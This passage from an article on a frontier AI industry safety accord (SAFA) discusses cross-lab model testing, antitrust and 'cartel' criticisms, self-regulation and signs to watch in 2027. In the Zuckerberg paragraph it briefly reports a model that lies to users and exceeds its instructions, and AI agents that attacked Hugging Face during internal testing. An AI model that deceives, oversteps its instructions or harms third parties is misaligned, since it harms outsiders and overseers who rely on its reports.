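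OpenAI and Anthropic have also been negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models. Each would get access to the other's commercial models through the ordinary programming interface and would promise not to keep the other's data. These terms reduce the risk to trade secrets, which is a serious obstacle to the kind of peer inspection nuclear operators use. Because the agreement covers only models already on sale, the tests could lead to a fix or a withdrawal but couldn't delay the original release. Musk went further and proposed that rivals test one another's models before release.

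### The charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere had written the 2022 statement on responsible deployment with OpenAI and AI21 Labs, so Gomez does not oppose companies agreeing on standards. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that the dispute is over who writes the rules, who takes part and whose interests the rules protect.

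Dominant companies have misused standards bodies before. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many American governments adopt as law, considered approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to the steel-pipe makers' actions. AI developers could exclude a competitor less openly, for example by writing a test on the assumption that a developer can monitor every user, which the publisher of an open model can't do.

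David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, makes a related objection. He calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that makers of many small custom models can't. If outside audits cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, and one with revenue of $200 million would spend 10 per cent.

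Hassabis and Amodei both answer the objection about cost by limiting their proposals to frontier developers. Ya Libnan adds that small models can be dangerous too, especially if users can download and alter them. Neither reply fully answers Gomez, because a company that escapes the tests this year may still want a say in rules that will apply to its next model. Hassabis's board, with its independent majority and open-source members, would have partly met this concern, but the companies have not said whether SAFA will have a similar one.

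### Antitrust waivers

Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", an effort to protect the leading companies' market position.

Developers have some reason to worry about antitrust law. American courts condemn certain agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, without considering whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Courts would probably apply this more lenient rule to a common test for dangerous abilities, but an agreement to hold back new models for three months looks more like rivals restricting supply. According to a Lawfare article, a coordinated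 pause may be both the most valuable thing the industry could do for safety and the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Legal caution could therefore push SAFA towards standards that have little effect on release dates.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a 2025 paper, finds that people inside the laboratories do fear antitrust scrutiny. Another Lawfare article proposes a remedy short of a full exemption, in which the FTC and the Justice Department would issue guidance saying that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. A 2004 law already gives standards organisations this treatment, though not the companies taking part, if their procedures are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. Admitting critics such as Cohere would strengthen SAFA's claim to this protection and help to answer both Gomez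 and Ferguson.

### Self-policing and companies' own incentives

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, argues in TechCentral that international standards on banking and money laundering worked because breaking them carried real penalties, and that a standard without penalties is only a suggestion. He also warns that a process limited to companies lets governments appear to be doing something.

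Amodei, one of the people behind SAFA, largely agrees. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes him as saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as "a complete solution". According to Diario TI, his reason is that one company that refuses to comply could endanger the public. He wants government agencies or licensed third parties to test models, and regulators to have the power to block training, internal use or release.

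The best reply to the critics is that a private body can start work while Congress does nothing, and that its tests and trained auditors would be useful to a later regulator. NERC's history supports this. But thezvi points out that major laboratories already test their models and use outside testers, and that this doesn't make the tests enforceable. If SAFA only standardises such testing, it may make results easier to compare without making anyone more likely to act on a bad one.

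Zuckerberg doubts that the industry needs coordinated intervention, because he thinks laboratories already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence for his view, since OpenAI held it back without any agreement requiring it. But customers would notice that model's faults, and a business doesn't want to pay for software that lies to it or exceeds its instructions. A developer's commercial incentive is weaker when the harm falls on strangers, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. Zuckerberg has since signed the accord, and Hindustan Times reports that he called it a starting point for industry-wide standards.

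### Evidence to look for in 2027

The accord's January deadline offers an early test of how strict it is. If the signatories publish their minimum internal standards, outsiders can compare them with what each company did in 2026. It would be a good sign if the standards required at least one company to change something, such as by giving its internal team the power to delay a launch. Six separate sets of standards, each matching a company's existing system, would suggest that the companies had again written down what they already did.

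An auditor's objection that made a company postpone or narrow a release would be stronger evidence, provided the system card named the auditor and the standard. A series of favourable audits would be ambiguous, because it could mean either that the controls work or that the auditors require too little.

Anthropic's next Mythos model could provide a similar test. If Anthropic submits it to outside testers before release and cites a SAFA standard as the reason, that will be a change from Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic instead cites a new law or a government order, the submission would not show that SAFA influenced the decision.

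Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum but did not sign the accord, so researchers could check whether the signatories increase their use of outside testers before release more than those two companies do. The sample would be very small. New York's law also takes effect in January 2027, so researchers would need to look closely at the reasons each company gave for any change.

Outsiders may start using the texts before developers change their releases. The accord would become a baseline if an FTC complaint cited a company's failure to hire an auditor, or if a judge treated SAFA's standards as evidence of reasonable care. If the founders' first definition of a frontier model covers all of their own strongest models, including those they use only internally, they will have accepted a constraint that most earlier agreements avoided.
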